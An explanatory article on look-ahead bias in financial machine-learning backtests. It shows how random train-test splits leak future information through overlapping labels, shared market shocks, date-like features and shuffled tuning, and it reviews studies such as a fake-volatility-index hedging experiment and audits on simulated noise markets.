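# Look-ahead bias in financial machine-learning backtests: random versus chronological train-test splits

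## What does a train-test split measure, and why does time order change the answer?

A backtest simulates the use of a forecast or trading rule on past data. Investment firms and academic researchers use backtests to judge strategies before anyone invests in them. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, surveyed nearly 250 analysts, portfolio managers and wealth managers, and half said they had run a backtest in the previous 12 months. According to the institute's *Backtesting & Simulation*, the purpose is to find out how a strategy would have performed if somebody had implemented it in the past. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that a backtest should show whether the predictability could have supported a profitable strategy in real time.

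To test a machine-learning model's forecasts, the researcher trains the model on some of the past data and scores it on the rest. If the test days are scattered among the training days, the score measures how well the model fills gaps in a period it has already fitted, whereas if they all come after the training days, it measures how well the model forecasts.

### A small example

An example model predicts whether a share's price will rise over the next 20 trading days. Each row of its data represents one trading day. The features are the model's inputs, such as the share's return over the past week, its volatility over the past month and the day's trading volume. The label is the outcome to predict: 1 if the price is higher 20 trading days later, 0 if it is not. The label horizon is the number of periods after the decision date over which the researcher measures the outcome. Here it is 20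 trading days, so the label for a day in early March is not known until about the end of the month.

The researcher divides the rows into three portions. They fit the model's parameters on the training data, use the validation data to choose between versions of the model, such as a simpler and a more complicated one, and set the test data aside until the end to calculate the reported score. *DPAL* (2026), a paper on forecasting financial series, uses a typical chronological split, with 2,399 observations from May 2012 to November 2021 for training, the next 344 for validation, and the last 685, from April 2023 to the end of 2025, for testing.

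A financial test also depends on the information set, which is everything a trader could have known at the moment of the decision. *When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a share backtest with horizons of 5 and 20 days. Its features use only market information available by the close of day t, the simulated purchase takes place at the opening of day t+1, and the return is measured from that opening price. A backtest that uses anything outside the information set suffers from look-ahead bias, which overstates its performance. Leakage is the broader term for any route by which such information reaches the model or its evaluation.

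Studies in this field often report two measures. One is AUC, which measures the quality of the predictions themselves. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen date after which the share price rose than to a randomly chosen date after which it did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0.55 means the model ranks 55% of such pairs correctly.

The Sharpe ratio measures the performance of trades based on the predictions. It is the average excess return (the return above that of a safe asset) divided by the standard deviation of that return, and analysts usually annualise it. A strategy with an average excess return of 0.04% a day and a standard deviation of 1% has a daily ratio of 0.04. Multiplying by the square root of 252, roughly the number of trading days in a year, gives about 0.63, which is realistic. In the correctly timed tests that Zhang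 and colleagues ran on large American shares from 2016 to 2024, six types of model reached Sharpe ratios between −0.20 and 0.79 after trading costs. The textbook section *A Typical Backtest* shows three simple portfolios with ratios from 2.19 to 3.35 and warns that such results are most likely faulty.

### Why ordinary machine learning shuffles its data

Outside finance, people usually shuffle all the rows before dividing them into training and test sets. This is a random split, because chance determines which set each observation goes into. Ordinary K-fold cross-validation extends the idea by dividing the data into K parts and testing on each in turn after training on the others. Both are interpolation-style splits, since training data lie before and after the test data.

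Shuffling the rows before splitting them prevents an arbitrary file order from affecting the split. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that in theory, where every row is an independent draw from one distribution, any split will do, including the first rows for training and the last for validation. In practice, somebody may have sorted the rows alphabetically, so the last fifth of the file differs from the rest for reasons irrelevant to the prediction. The same textbook makes an exception where the order carries information worth preserving. For example, one may want to train a classifier of product reviews on the earlier reviews and validate it on the later ones.

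The assumption behind the shuffle is weaker than independence. Statisticians call it exchangeability: the joint probability of a sequence of observations stays the same under any reordering. In symbols, for every permutation π of the positions 1 to N,

P(X₁, X₂, …, X_N) = P(X_π(1), X_π(2), …, X_π(N)).

Observations can be dependent and still exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability. For example, one coin lands heads 90% of the time and another 10%, and someone picks one at random and tosses it repeatedly without saying which it is. The tosses are dependent, because a first head makes it likely that the coin is the heads-prone one, which raises the probability of a second head from 0.5 to 0.82. They are also exchangeable, so heads-then-tails has the same probability as tails-then-heads, 0.09. If a researcher hides a random fifth of the tosses and predicts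 them from the rest, the score is a fair guide to how well the same method would predict further tosses of that coin.

### Why market data lack exchangeability

Share returns are not independent of one another, even though yesterday's return is little help in predicting the direction of today's. The linear correlation between successive returns is close to zero except over very short intervals, but *Econophysics* (2009), a review of the statistics of prices, warns that this does not imply independence. The size of price moves persists. Benoit Mandelbrot observed in 1963 that "large changes tend to be followed by large changes", whatever their sign, and small ones by small ones, a pattern called volatility clustering. *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* (Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues, 2023) cites work on S&P 500 futures in which the size of five-minute returns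 stayed positively correlated with its own past for at least 100 intervals, which is more than eight hours of trading.

If daily price moves were exchangeable, the sequence large, large, small, small would be as probable as large, small, large, small. Clustering makes the first sequence more probable. Some evidence suggests that reversing the time order also changes the statistics. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues describe a study of the daily prices of 280 stocks from 2000 to 2009 in which falls tended to precede higher volatility, but higher volatility did not tend to precede falls. Other researchers have not always found this effect.

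The distribution of market returns also changes, sometimes overnight and sometimes gradually. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025) treat such shifts as a more serious problem than short-lived dependence between observations. They study a method that uses errors on held-out data to set error bands around forecasts. They find that the method's guarantee weakens only slightly when the distribution is stable and the series has a short memory. The guarantee offers little protection when the distribution shifts, because bands set in a calm period are too narrow for a turbulent one. In the 20-day example, a long market decline would turn most labels to 0 for months, and a model fitted to the preceding years of rising prices would have had no sign of the change in its training data.

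The third difficulty appears with a panel, which holds data on many assets observed on the same dates. Assets typically move together with the market, as the textbook section *Stylized Facts* notes. The American panel of Zhang and colleagues has up to 439 shares on each day, and those 439 rows share whatever the market did that day. A random split by row would put about 351 of them in training and 88 in the test, so the test would contain no day that was new to the model. (The exposure is greatest with a date tag, a feature whose value identifies the day.)

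### Two splits on a ten-day timeline

Suppose the data cover ten days and the researcher holds out two of them for testing. To keep the example simple, we ignore the 20-day horizon and give each day a single outcome, y₁ to y₁₀. A random split might hold out days 4 and 7. A chronological split must hold out days 9 and 10, because every training observation has to precede every test observation.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
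|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | train | train | train | **test** | train | train | **test** | train | train | train |
| Chronological split | train | train | train | train | train | train | train | train | **test** | **test** |

Both rows have eight training days and two test days, but the scores they produce estimate different quantities. For day 4, the random split grades the prediction

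p(y₄ | y₁, y₂, y₃, y₅, y₆, y₈, y₉, y₁₀),

with known days on both sides. For day 9, the chronological split grades

p(y₉ | y₁, y₂, …, y₈),

with known days on one side only. The random split estimates performance on a missing day inside a known period. The chronological split estimates performance on days after the data end. Liu and Rue (2022), in *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models*, draw the same contrast for the extreme case of leaving out one observation at a time, and note that statisticians usually call prediction from both sides interpolation, or the imputation of missing values. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, explain what goes wrong when someone reads that score as a forecast score: observations from after day t inform the prediction for day t, and the estimate comes out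 too optimistic.

Only performance on days after the training data shows how a model would do in trading, because a trader at the close of day 8 has only eight days of data. A random split can break this condition even when each row's features use only past data. Chen and colleagues separate two cutoffs in any historical forecast: the last date in the inputs and the last date in the data used to set the model's parameters. Under the random split above, the inputs for day 4 may stop at day 4 while the parameters come from a fit that runs to day 10, so a trader on day 4 could not have had that model.

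Filling gaps in past data can still be a legitimate task. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of models for tabular data, gives the example of two practitioners with the same card transaction records. Alice wants to find which past transactions were fraudulent so that investigators can follow them up. A random split suits her task because her unlabelled cases come from the same historical pool as her labelled ones, and a chronological split would understate how well her model does. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens. He needs a chronological split because all his cases lie in the future, and a random split would overstate the performance of models that exploit the leak. In a market setting, Alice might be reconstructing a day's volatility that a data supplier had lost. Anyone who intends to trade on the forecast is in Bob's position.

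Interpolation and extrapolation differ by degree. Liu and Rue observe that a forecast one step ahead is closer to interpolation than a forecast two steps ahead, and *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) similarly describes the two as ends of a continuum in mapping. A chronological test can therefore also be too easy, if it covers only the week after training but the real strategy has to run for a year without refitting. A walk-forward test refits the model as the training window advances, so it can match the refitting schedule a trader would use.

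### How often a test day has neighbours in training

A short calculation shows how thoroughly a random split surrounds its test days. Let each day enter training with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and consider a test day away from the ends of the sample. The probability that both adjacent days are in training is

0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

The probability that neither is in training is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so at least one of them is in training with probability

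1 − 0.04 = 0.96.

The probability that at least one day within two days of a test day is in training is higher, at 1 − 0.2⁴, or 0.998. These results change slightly if the researcher fixes the number of test days exactly. In a sample of 1,000 days, an interior test day then has both neighbours in training with probability 0.641 and at least one with probability 0.960. In the ten-day timeline, it has both with probability 7/9 and always has at least one.

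In a chronological split, every training day comes before every test day. Only the first test day can be adjacent to a training day, and if a validation period separates the two sets, no test day is. In the *DPAL* split, the test period runs from 345 to 1,029 observations after the last training day.

Training on a test observation's neighbours in time helps a model more when adjacent observations are alike and the model can fit individual ones closely. In an extreme example, *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues, 2026) predicted a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker's fuel use from about 3.88 million records taken one second apart. Under a random split, two models built from many decision trees had R² scores of 0.99 and 0.98. R² is the share of the variation that a model explains, where 1 is perfect and a negative value is worse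 than always predicting the average. Under a chronological split of the same records, the two models scored −0.36 and −0.10, while the simpler linear models improved. Consecutive seconds of sailing are almost identical, unlike consecutive daily share returns, so there is no reason to expect a drop this large in every market backtest.

The difference between random and chronological splits can also be negligible. *Backtesting and Time Series Validation*, a chapter from Stanford's MS&E 125 course, fits a linear regression with four features to daily air quality in Los Angeles. A random split gives an R² of 0.664. Training on 2021 and 2022 and testing on 2023 gives a slightly better R² of 0.686, although the average error in the index rises from 15.4 to 16.4 points. A regression with five coefficients can memorize little about individual days. The two test sets also cover different dates, so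 part of the difference reflects how hard 2023 was to predict. Using the previous day's value as the forecast gave an average error of 16.1 points on the 2023 data, smaller than the model's.

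## How does a random split let a model use the future?

A random split inflates the test score only if the training rows contain information about the test day's outcome and the model can find those rows and reproduce that information. Having training days on both sides of the test day is not enough, as the air-quality regression showed. Market data can meet both conditions in six ways, and several usually apply at once.

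### Overlapping feature windows

Many market models take a window of recent history as input. Suppose each row holds the latest 20 daily returns and the window advances one day at a time. One row contains r₁ to r₂₀ and the next contains r₂ to r₂₁, so they share 19 returns. Daniel (2019), in *Financial Time Series Data Processing for Machine Learning*, points out that after shuffling such rows and splitting them, up to 95% of the data in a validation row can also appear in a training row.

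A trader on the test day would have known all 20 returns, so the shared inputs break no rule by themselves. They matter because the test row and its neighbour look nearly the same to the model, which will tend to give them similar predictions. If their labels are also similar, the prediction will be good for a reason that has nothing to do with forecasting. (The windows also place the answer itself among the training inputs, since the return on day 21 appears in the rows for days 21 to 40. An ordinary supervised model only learns to map each row's inputs to that row's label, so it cannot easily look the answer up there.)

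*Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compares clean and leaky tests of LSTMs, a type of neural network for sequences. Building the windows before splitting the data causes the leak. Ten-fold cross-validation was the most vulnerable design, with a gain in root-mean-square error of more than 20.5% at the top of the range, in some configurations. The experiments were not specific to finance.

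### Overlapping labels

According to *The 10 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail* (López de Prado, 2017), almost all machine-learning papers in finance label each observation by its return over a fixed number of periods. When that horizon is longer than the gap between rows, consecutive labels share returns. A market in which nothing can be forecast shows exactly how much a model gains from this overlap.

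Let the daily returns r be independent, with mean zero and variance s². The label for day t is the sum of the next h returns:

Yₜ = rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + … + rₜ₊ₕ.

Its variance is hs². The next day's label loses the first of these returns and gains a new one at the end, so

Yₜ − Yₜ₊₁ = rₜ₊₁ − rₜ₊ₕ₊₁.

A model that copies the next day's label therefore makes an error with variance 2s², whatever the horizon. Its R² is

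1 − 2s²/(hs²) = 1 − 2/h.

Copying the previous day's label gives the same result. If both neighbours are in training, the model can average them, and for h of 2 or more the error becomes

Yₜ − ½(Yₜ₋₁ + Yₜ₊₁) = ½(rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊ₕ − rₜ − rₜ₊ₕ₊₁).

Four independent returns, each with a weight of one half, have a combined variance of s², so using two neighbours raises R² to 1 − 1/h. When h = 20, R² is 0.90 with one neighbour and 0.95 with two.

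The directional accuracy is just as impressive. Two labels d days apart share h − d returns, so their correlation is (h − d)/h, a formula that Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, also uses. If the returns are normally distributed, two quantities with mean zero and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability

P(same sign) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

For adjacent 20-day labels, ρ is 0.95, and the probability that the two labels have the same sign is about 90%. The average of the test label's two neighbours has a correlation of √(1 − 1/h) with the test label, which is 0.975 for h = 20 and raises the probability to about 93%.

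Copying becomes less useful as the nearest training day moves away:

| Distance to the copied label (h = 20) | Returns in common | Correlation | R² from copying | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 19 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 90% |
| 5 days | 15 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 77% |
| 10 days | 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 67% |
| 15 days | 5 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 58% |
| 20 days | 0 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 50% |

An 80/20 random split places most test days at the top of this table. About 64% of test days have both neighbouring days in the training set, and another 32% have one. A model that averages the two neighbours' labels when both are in the training set, and otherwise copies the nearest training label, would reach an R² of about 0.93 over the whole test set.

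The true forecast R² is zero. At the close of day t, the returns still to come are independent of everything in the information set. For any forecast f that uses only that information, the mean squared error is

E[(Yₜ − f)²] = hs² + E[f²].

This cannot be smaller than hs², the variance of the label. The best forecast is therefore zero every day, which has an R² of zero, and any other forecast has a negative R². A trader copying a label would have to use Yₜ₋ₕ, the latest one whose returns are all known. It shares no returns with Yₜ, so the trader would be at the bottom of the table, with an R² of −1 and the right direction half the time.

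Some published results are in the range that copying can produce. In *Machine learning in weekly movement prediction*, Gui (2024) suspects that several studies reporting directional accuracies of 80% to more than 90% have look-ahead bias, especially where the researchers shuffled the data before splitting it. Gui did not rerun those studies. Overlapping labels could explain these accuracies only in studies where the prediction horizon covers several rows.

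### Shared market shocks in a panel

In a panel, a random split can leak the outcome of the test day into training even when no labels overlap in time, because the returns on different shares on the same date are correlated. If the American panel of Zhang and colleagues were split at random, the training set would include about 351 other shares from the same day as each test observation.

Suppose the market's move accounts for a quarter of the variance of each share's daily return, and the rest is specific to the share. Averaging the 351 training labels for a date cancels nearly all the share-specific movements and leaves the market's move. This average predicts the returns of the 88 test shares with an R² of about 0.25. If returns are normally distributed, it gives the right direction about two-thirds of the time. A trader could not have used it, because all 439 returns become known at the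 same time.

Holding out whole assets does not solve this problem. Cerqua, Letta and Pinto (2024), in *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data*, note that if every period still appears in both sets, the model can learn common shocks and trends from the training units. The same applies across countries. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) shows that the German DAX and the American S&P 500 have followed each other closely through crises and periods of growth, so training on one index gives the model indirect information about the other over the same dates.

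### Slow-moving features as date tags

To use any of this information, the model has to match a test row with training rows from about the same time. It could do this with a date column. It could also use a feature that changes slowly, such as an interest rate, a long moving average or the level of a share index, because the feature's value narrows down when the row was recorded.

Suppose a central bank's policy rate stood at 1.75% for only four months in the sample, and share prices fell for most of that time. A decision tree, which divides the data by whether a feature is above or below some value, can isolate the rows with that rate and predict a fall for all of them. A random 80/20 split puts about a fifth of those days in the test set, where the rule does well. The tree has used the rate to identify a period when shares mostly fell, and may have learned nothing about how interest rates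 affect shares. A feature with no economic content, such as an artificial volatility index made from random numbers, would work too, provided it moved slowly.

A moving average shows how strong the tag can be. Suppose an exponential average of independent daily returns halves the weight on a past return every 40 days (its half-life). The average typically changes by 0.19 of its own standard deviation from one day to the next, while its values on two days far apart typically differ by 1.41 standard deviations. A single average still has similar values on many unrelated dates, but a combination of averages with different half-lives is much less likely to recur. In a panel, a feature that has the same value for every asset on a date, such as yesterday's market return, can identify the date even if it changes quickly.

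A model can match rows by date even when the researcher intended it to match them on something else. In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, Nagel (2025) examined a very flexible forecasting method that gives more weight to past returns whose predictors resembled today's. In short training windows, this resemblance mostly reflected closeness in time, so the forecast became an average of past returns weighted toward the most recent. This was essentially a momentum strategy, which bets that recent price moves will continue. The method used only returns from before the forecast date, but under a random split, the same kind of weighting would also use returns from the days just after it.

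### Knowledge of later regimes

A random split can also let a model learn what kind of period a test day belongs to. Suppose that daily returns are independent, but the probability of a rise is 55% on four-fifths of days and 40% on the rest, which belong to a long market decline. Always predicting a rise is correct 52% of the time. A model given each day's date and trained on days from throughout the decline can learn to predict falls during it, which raises the accuracy to 56%. Someone trading as the decline began would not yet have known about it. Once it was under way, recent returns would have been legitimate but weaker evidence of it.

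Cerqua and colleagues used data on 3,058 American counties from 2000 to 2019 to predict whether income per person would fall in a given year. For 2009, during the Great Recession, their random forests (averages of many decision trees) had an average AUC of 0.692 with leakage and 0.442 without it. Across all years the gap was much smaller, at 0.759 with leakage and 0.708 without. The split accounts for only part of the difference, because the leaky group also includes models with predictors from the same year as the outcome, such as that year's unemployment.

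In news data, the vocabulary can reveal the market regime. Xue, Guesmi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP*, predicted the direction of share prices from articles. They warn that a model trained on a random sample of articles from a rally learns the names, phrases and return patterns of that rally, which also appear in the test set.

Overlapping labels stop leaking once the nearest training day is h days away, but a wider gap does not remove what the model has learned about the regime. Li makes this point with a process whose values are independent from day to day but whose distribution drifts. A model trained on later data from this process still learns about conditions that nobody could have known at the time, even though there is no dependence for a gap to remove.

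### Tuning and early stopping on shuffled data

Researchers also use held-out data to tune settings such as the depth of a tree. With neural networks, they often use early stopping, which ends training when the validation error stops falling. If the validation set is chosen at random, a setting that helps the model copy neighbouring periods looks like an improvement. Early stopping can then let training continue long after the network has begun to memorise individual periods, because memorising them keeps lowering the validation error.

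The unforecastable 20-day labels show how badly this can turn out. Suppose a model predicts the average label of the k training days nearest in time, and the researcher has to choose k. Shuffled validation gives an R² of 0.90 for k = 1, 0.95 for k = 2 and about zero for a k large enough to average the whole sample. The researcher chooses 2. On later days, beyond the reach of any overlap, the prediction is the average of the last two training labels. This has a variance of 19s² and no relation to the outcome, so the R² is

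1 − (20s² + 19s²)/(20s²) = −0.95.

The very large k would have been best. A separate chronological test would give the −0.95, so the leak would harm the choice of model without inflating the final score. The leak does inflate the final score if the researcher reports the validation result instead.

In *EasyResearch*, a paper on forecasting software they developed, Hassanat and Altarawneh (2026) tried shuffled selection on five random walks, series whose changes are unpredictable. In all five, the chosen machine-learning model did worse on later data than repeating the last value. The shuffled procedure scored only machine-learning models, so it could not have chosen this simple rule. Its error estimates are more telling, because they were 20% lower than the chosen models' errors on later data. On a separate set of 15 series, including airline passenger numbers and the flow of the Nile, models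 chosen by a comparison in time order had 14% lower errors on later data than those chosen by the shuffled procedure. However, 15 series is a small sample, and the difference in bias between the shuffled and time-ordered scores was not statistically significant.

Trying more settings makes the problem worse. Even without leakage, the best of many useless strategies looks good by luck. In *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, Nikolopoulos (2026) simulated picking the best of 100 strategies on pure noise. The winner's t-statistic, which measures an average return relative to its sampling error, had a mean size of 2.79 on the data used to pick it, above the conventional significance threshold of 1.96, but 0.82 on later data. Li explains that leakage adds to this effect because the search then favours the setting that benefits most from the leak.

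### What a model needs to exploit the leak

To use the future, a model needs a feature that locates the relevant training rows and enough capacity to memorise their labels. Li tested a model that had both on 3,000 simulated days of independent normal returns, with 20-day labels. The features were four exponential averages of past returns, with half-lives of 5, 10, 20 and 40 days. The model was a one-nearest-neighbour rule, which finds the training row with the most similar features and copies its label. Shuffled five-fold cross-validation gave a correlation of 0.318 between predictions and outcomes, although the true correlation was zero. When the folds were five unbroken blocks of time, the correlation was 0.004. The model trained on the same amount of future data in both designs, but with blocks, only the test days near a block's edge were close in time to any training days.

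Li then removed the training days nearest to each test day, which is the idea behind purging. With only the test day itself removed, the correlation was 0.340. It fell to 0.134 when Li removed two days on each side, to 0.040 with six and to about zero with fourteen. Even 0.340 is far below the 0.95 that copying an adjacent label would give, because the most similar row often came from another period. A better date tag would bring the score closer to 0.95.

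Removing the features that help a model locate a row in time appears to narrow the gap between shuffled and time-ordered tests. In *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026), a tree ensemble with a full set of features, including lagged and daily features shared by neighbouring hours, had an error of 11.02% under shuffled cross-validation and 11.61% to 11.69% under three time-ordered tests. With weather inputs alone, all four errors were within 0.25 percentage points of each other.

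How much a model can memorise depends on its type. A one-nearest-neighbour rule stores every training label. A decision tree can split the data until each group holds a single row, and *When do Random Forests work?* (2025) notes that fully grown forests can reproduce their training data exactly if every tree uses all the rows. A large neural network can do much the same if it trains for long enough. A small linear model has to fit every period with the same few coefficients. In Li's setting, 3,000 days contain only 150 non-overlapping 20-day labels, so a linear model with four coefficients could explain about 3% (4/150) of their variance by chance. The number of free parameters matters more than the linear form, since a linear regression with a separate coefficient for every month could memorise each month's average return.

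Xue and colleagues compared models of different capacity on the same features, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for a model with no skill and 1 for a perfect one. With headlines converted to numbers by MiniLM, a small language model, logistic regression scored 0.059 under random splits and 0.037 under a chronological split. A random forest scored 0.178 under random splits and 0.033 under the chronological one. The forest had no advantage in forecasting, but it scored three times as high as logistic regression under random splits. Richer features also widened the gap between random and chronological scores. For a forest using word counts from the headlines, adding the article text and then numerical data raised the random-split score from 0.045 to 0.106 and then 0.157, while the chronological score only rose from 0.024 to 0.032.

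In the main comparisons by Xue and colleagues, random splits multiplied the scores of linear models by 1.1 to 2.8 and those of tree ensembles by up to 6.5. They caution that these ratios become unstable when the chronological score is near zero, so the differences between scores are more reliable. The pattern has exceptions. One tree ensemble that used only headline words did slightly better under the chronological split, and in the county data of Cerqua and colleagues, leakage also improved the logistic regressions. Predictors from the same year as the outcome can help a simple model without any memorising.

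### With a one-day horizon and one asset

Some of the routes close if the label is the next day's return on a single asset:

| Route | With h = 1 and one asset |
|---|---|
| Overlapping feature windows | Remains, but only helps to locate neighbouring days |
| Overlapping labels | Disappears, because each return belongs to one label |
| Shared market shocks | Disappears, because no other asset has a row for that date |
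| Date tags | Remains, but helps only if outcomes on nearby days are alike |
| Later regimes | Remains if the distribution of returns changes over time |
| Tuning on shuffled data | Remains wherever date tags or regimes can improve the validation score |

If daily returns are also independent and their distribution never changes, a neighbour's label doesn't help predict the test label, and copying it gives an R² of 1 − 2/1, or −1. A model of the next day's volatility can still gain from neighbouring days with h = 1, because large price moves cluster together and the training days just after the test day indicate whether the market was turbulent.

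## Can a random split make pure noise look useful?

Nobody knows how predictable real markets are, so a high score on real data could be partly genuine. Researchers can remove this doubt with a test whose answer is known, such as giving a model an extra input unrelated to the market or simulating a market with unpredictable returns. If the score still rises, the gain is an artefact of the test.

### A fake volatility index

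In *Statistical Hedging with Neural Networks*, Wang (2021) tested a useless input in experiments, run jointly with Johannes Ruf, on hedging options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. An investor who sells an option can offset its price changes by holding some of the underlying asset. The hedging error is the part of the price change that the holding doesn't offset. The benchmark takes the size of the holding, called the hedging ratio, from the Black-Scholes formula, a standard pricing model that assumes constant volatility.

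Wang compared this benchmark with a three-coefficient linear regression and a neural network, both trained to choose the hedging ratio for the coming day. Their inputs describe the individual option, including how strongly its price responds to the underlying asset and to volatility. Each model's score is the percentage difference between its mean squared hedging error and the benchmark's.

One dataset came from a simulation of the Black-Scholes model. The Black-Scholes ratio is close to optimal on this data, so a trained model should do slightly worse, because it has to estimate the ratio from a limited sample. The other dataset contains real S&P 500 options data, divided into 14 time windows.

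The baseline run uses a chronological split, with roughly the last sixth of the days in each window as the test set. Another run keeps that split and adds a "fake VIX" to the inputs. The real VIX is an index of the volatility that option prices imply for the S&P 500. Wang simulated the fake one independently of both datasets, as a random series that starts at 13 and tends to drift back towards 15. The permuted run omits the fake VIX and randomly reassigns the rows to training, validation and test, without changing the size of each set. The last run combines the random split with the fake VIX. Permuting changes which options are in the test set, so Wang recalculated the benchmark's error each time.

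| Run | Split | Simulated Black-Scholes data | S&P 500 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Chronological | Regression about 0.2% worse than benchmark, network about 2% worse | Both about 19% better than benchmark |
| Fake VIX | Chronological | Both worse than in the baseline run | Both worse than in the baseline run, especially the network |
| Permuted | Random | Both about 3% better than benchmark | Both better than in the baseline run |
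| Permuted with fake VIX | Random | Network about 7% better than benchmark | Network about 29% better than benchmark |

The fake VIX made both models worse under the chronological split, which is the right result because a useless input gives a model more noise to fit. The same input made both models look better under the random split, and on the simulated data the network appeared to beat a benchmark that is almost impossible to beat.

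### Why one noise value identifies the day

Many options trade on the same day, and they all depend on the same move in the underlying asset. Suppose a share costs 100, its volatility is 20% a year and interest rates are zero. A call option (the right to buy the share at 100) with a month left has a Black-Scholes hedging ratio of 0.51, so the seller holds 0.51 of a share.

If the share rises by 2.52 the next day, which is two standard deviations, the option gains about 1.45, and the seller needs to hold 1.45/2.52, or 0.58 of a share, to cover this. If the share falls by 2.52, the option loses about 1.12, and the right holding is 0.44 of a share. A seller who knows the direction in advance can choose the right holding and cover the move, while one who doesn't can do little better than hold 0.51 of a share, which leaves about 0.16 or 0.17 uncovered either way.

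A random split can reveal the direction of the share's move. Suppose the fake VIX is 17.3 on a day when the share rises sharply. Every option on that day has 17.3 among its inputs, and the random split puts most of them in training. From these, the network can learn that a larger holding works better when the fake VIX is near 17.3. It then applies this to the test options from the same day, where it works because of the same rise in the share. The fake VIX has nothing to do with option prices, but it lets the network identify the day.

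In the simulated data, each day's move is independent of the others and volatility never changes, so the only training rows with information about a test option's outcome are other options from the same day. The network can use the fake VIX as a day tag better than the regression can, because the regression has to apply the same coefficient to it every day.

The permuted run shows a gain of about 3% without any added tag. One likely reason is that the ordinary inputs are weak date tags. For example, options with the same expiry date all have the same time left on a given day. Also, even a regression that cannot identify single days has fitted its three coefficients to the same price moves that determine the test errors.

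### How the noise changes the choice of model

On the S&P 500 options, the regression and the network perform about equally under the chronological split, reducing error by 18.7% and 18.9%. A researcher seeing these results would have no reason to prefer the network. With permuted rows and the fake VIX, the network's error reduction rises to about 29%, and the researcher might conclude that the data contain complicated patterns that only a network can find.

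Most of the 19% is probably real. Volatility tends to fall when share prices rise, which partly offsets the rise's effect on a call's value, so the seller of a call needs a smaller holding than the formula suggests. The opposite applies to puts, which give the right to sell. Wang tested a fixed rule that multiplies the Black-Scholes ratio by 0.9 for calls and 1.1 for puts. It reduced the error by 14.8% without training, although the idea for it came from the earlier results on the same data.

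The difference between 19% and 29% would matter to an investor. If the average return on a hedged option does not depend on the hedge, reducing the mean squared error by a fraction x multiplies the position's Sharpe ratio by

1/√(1 − x).

A 19% reduction raises the Sharpe ratio by 11%, and a 29% reduction appears to raise it by 19%.

Wang and Ruf (2022), in *A note on spurious model selection*, stress that breaking the time structure inflates performance "even if the model concerns only a single time period". Shuffling the rows of this kind of data seems harmless because each row holds one option over one day and looks self-contained. Several published studies of option pricing and hedging have used random splits.

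On the real data, the extra gain has more than one cause. Any gain the fake VIX adds to the permuted run must be an artefact, because the series is independent of the market. The gain from permuting alone also comes partly from training on later market conditions. In the earliest of the 14 windows, both trained models did worse than the benchmark under the chronological split, probably because the test period was very different from the training period. Permuting helped most in that window because it put rows from the test period into training.

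The size of the artefact also varied a lot, with the improvement over the baseline run reaching 20% in some of the 20 repetitions on simulated data. It was largest where the network had done worst in the baseline run, partly because a poor result there leaves more room for improvement. The gain also depends on how many options share each day and how well the network can distinguish between days, so there is no reason to expect 7% or ten percentage points in a test on, say, daily share returns.

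### Simulated markets with nothing to predict

Nikolopoulos goes further and replaces the whole market with noise. His audit takes a complete workflow, from building the features and tuning the model to choosing the trades, and runs it unchanged on simulated returns. In four of his five simulated markets, the expected return is zero whatever happened before:

E[rₜ | r₁, …, rₜ₋₁] = 0.

A workflow that regularly finds significant profits in such a market must contain an error. Each of the five markets is designed to expose a different kind of error.

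| Simulated market | How the returns behave | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | Independent, with 20% annual volatility | Luck from trying many strategies |
| Switching volatility | Volatility switches between 10% and 30%, staying at each level for 50 days on average | Scaling or trading rules that use future volatility |
| Bid-ask bounce | Unpredictable returns plus a temporary bounce in the recorded price | Errors in the timing of trades |
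| Common factor | One market-wide factor plus independent noise | Mistaking exposure to the market for skill |
| Volatility clustering | Large moves tend to follow large moves | Unreliable significance tests |

The bid-ask bounce is the exception to the zero-expectation rule. Recorded trades alternate between the price at which dealers buy and the higher price at which they sell, so a fall tends to follow a recorded rise. In the simulation, each observed return is the latest shock minus half the previous one, which gives successive returns a correlation of −0.5/(1 + 0.5²), or −0.4. A model can forecast these returns, but a real trader would lose the apparent profit to the gap between the two prices.

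Nikolopoulos checked the audit on strategies whose faults he knew. One traded on random signals, and its results on later data were significant in 4.6% to 6.9% of simulations, close to the 5% expected by chance. Another, which had access to the next day's return, was significant every time, with an average t-statistic of about 42 in white noise. A strategy that bets on reversals was significant in 4.1% to 6.5% of simulations in three of the markets, but in every simulation of the market with the bid-ask bounce. Testing in time order does not expose this error because the bounce continues in the later data.

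A simulated market can also explain what a model does on real data. Nikolopoulos trained a neural network to trade SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. It traded on 69.4% of calm days and 88.7% of volatile ones. On simulated returns with volatility clustering but no predictable direction, the same workflow traded on 68.9% of calm days and 79.1% of volatile ones. High volatility pushed the model's scores past fixed trading thresholds whether or not there was anything to forecast, so trading more often on volatile days was not by itself evidence of skill. On the real test data, the network beat holding the fund by 0.39% a year, a difference that was not statistically significant.

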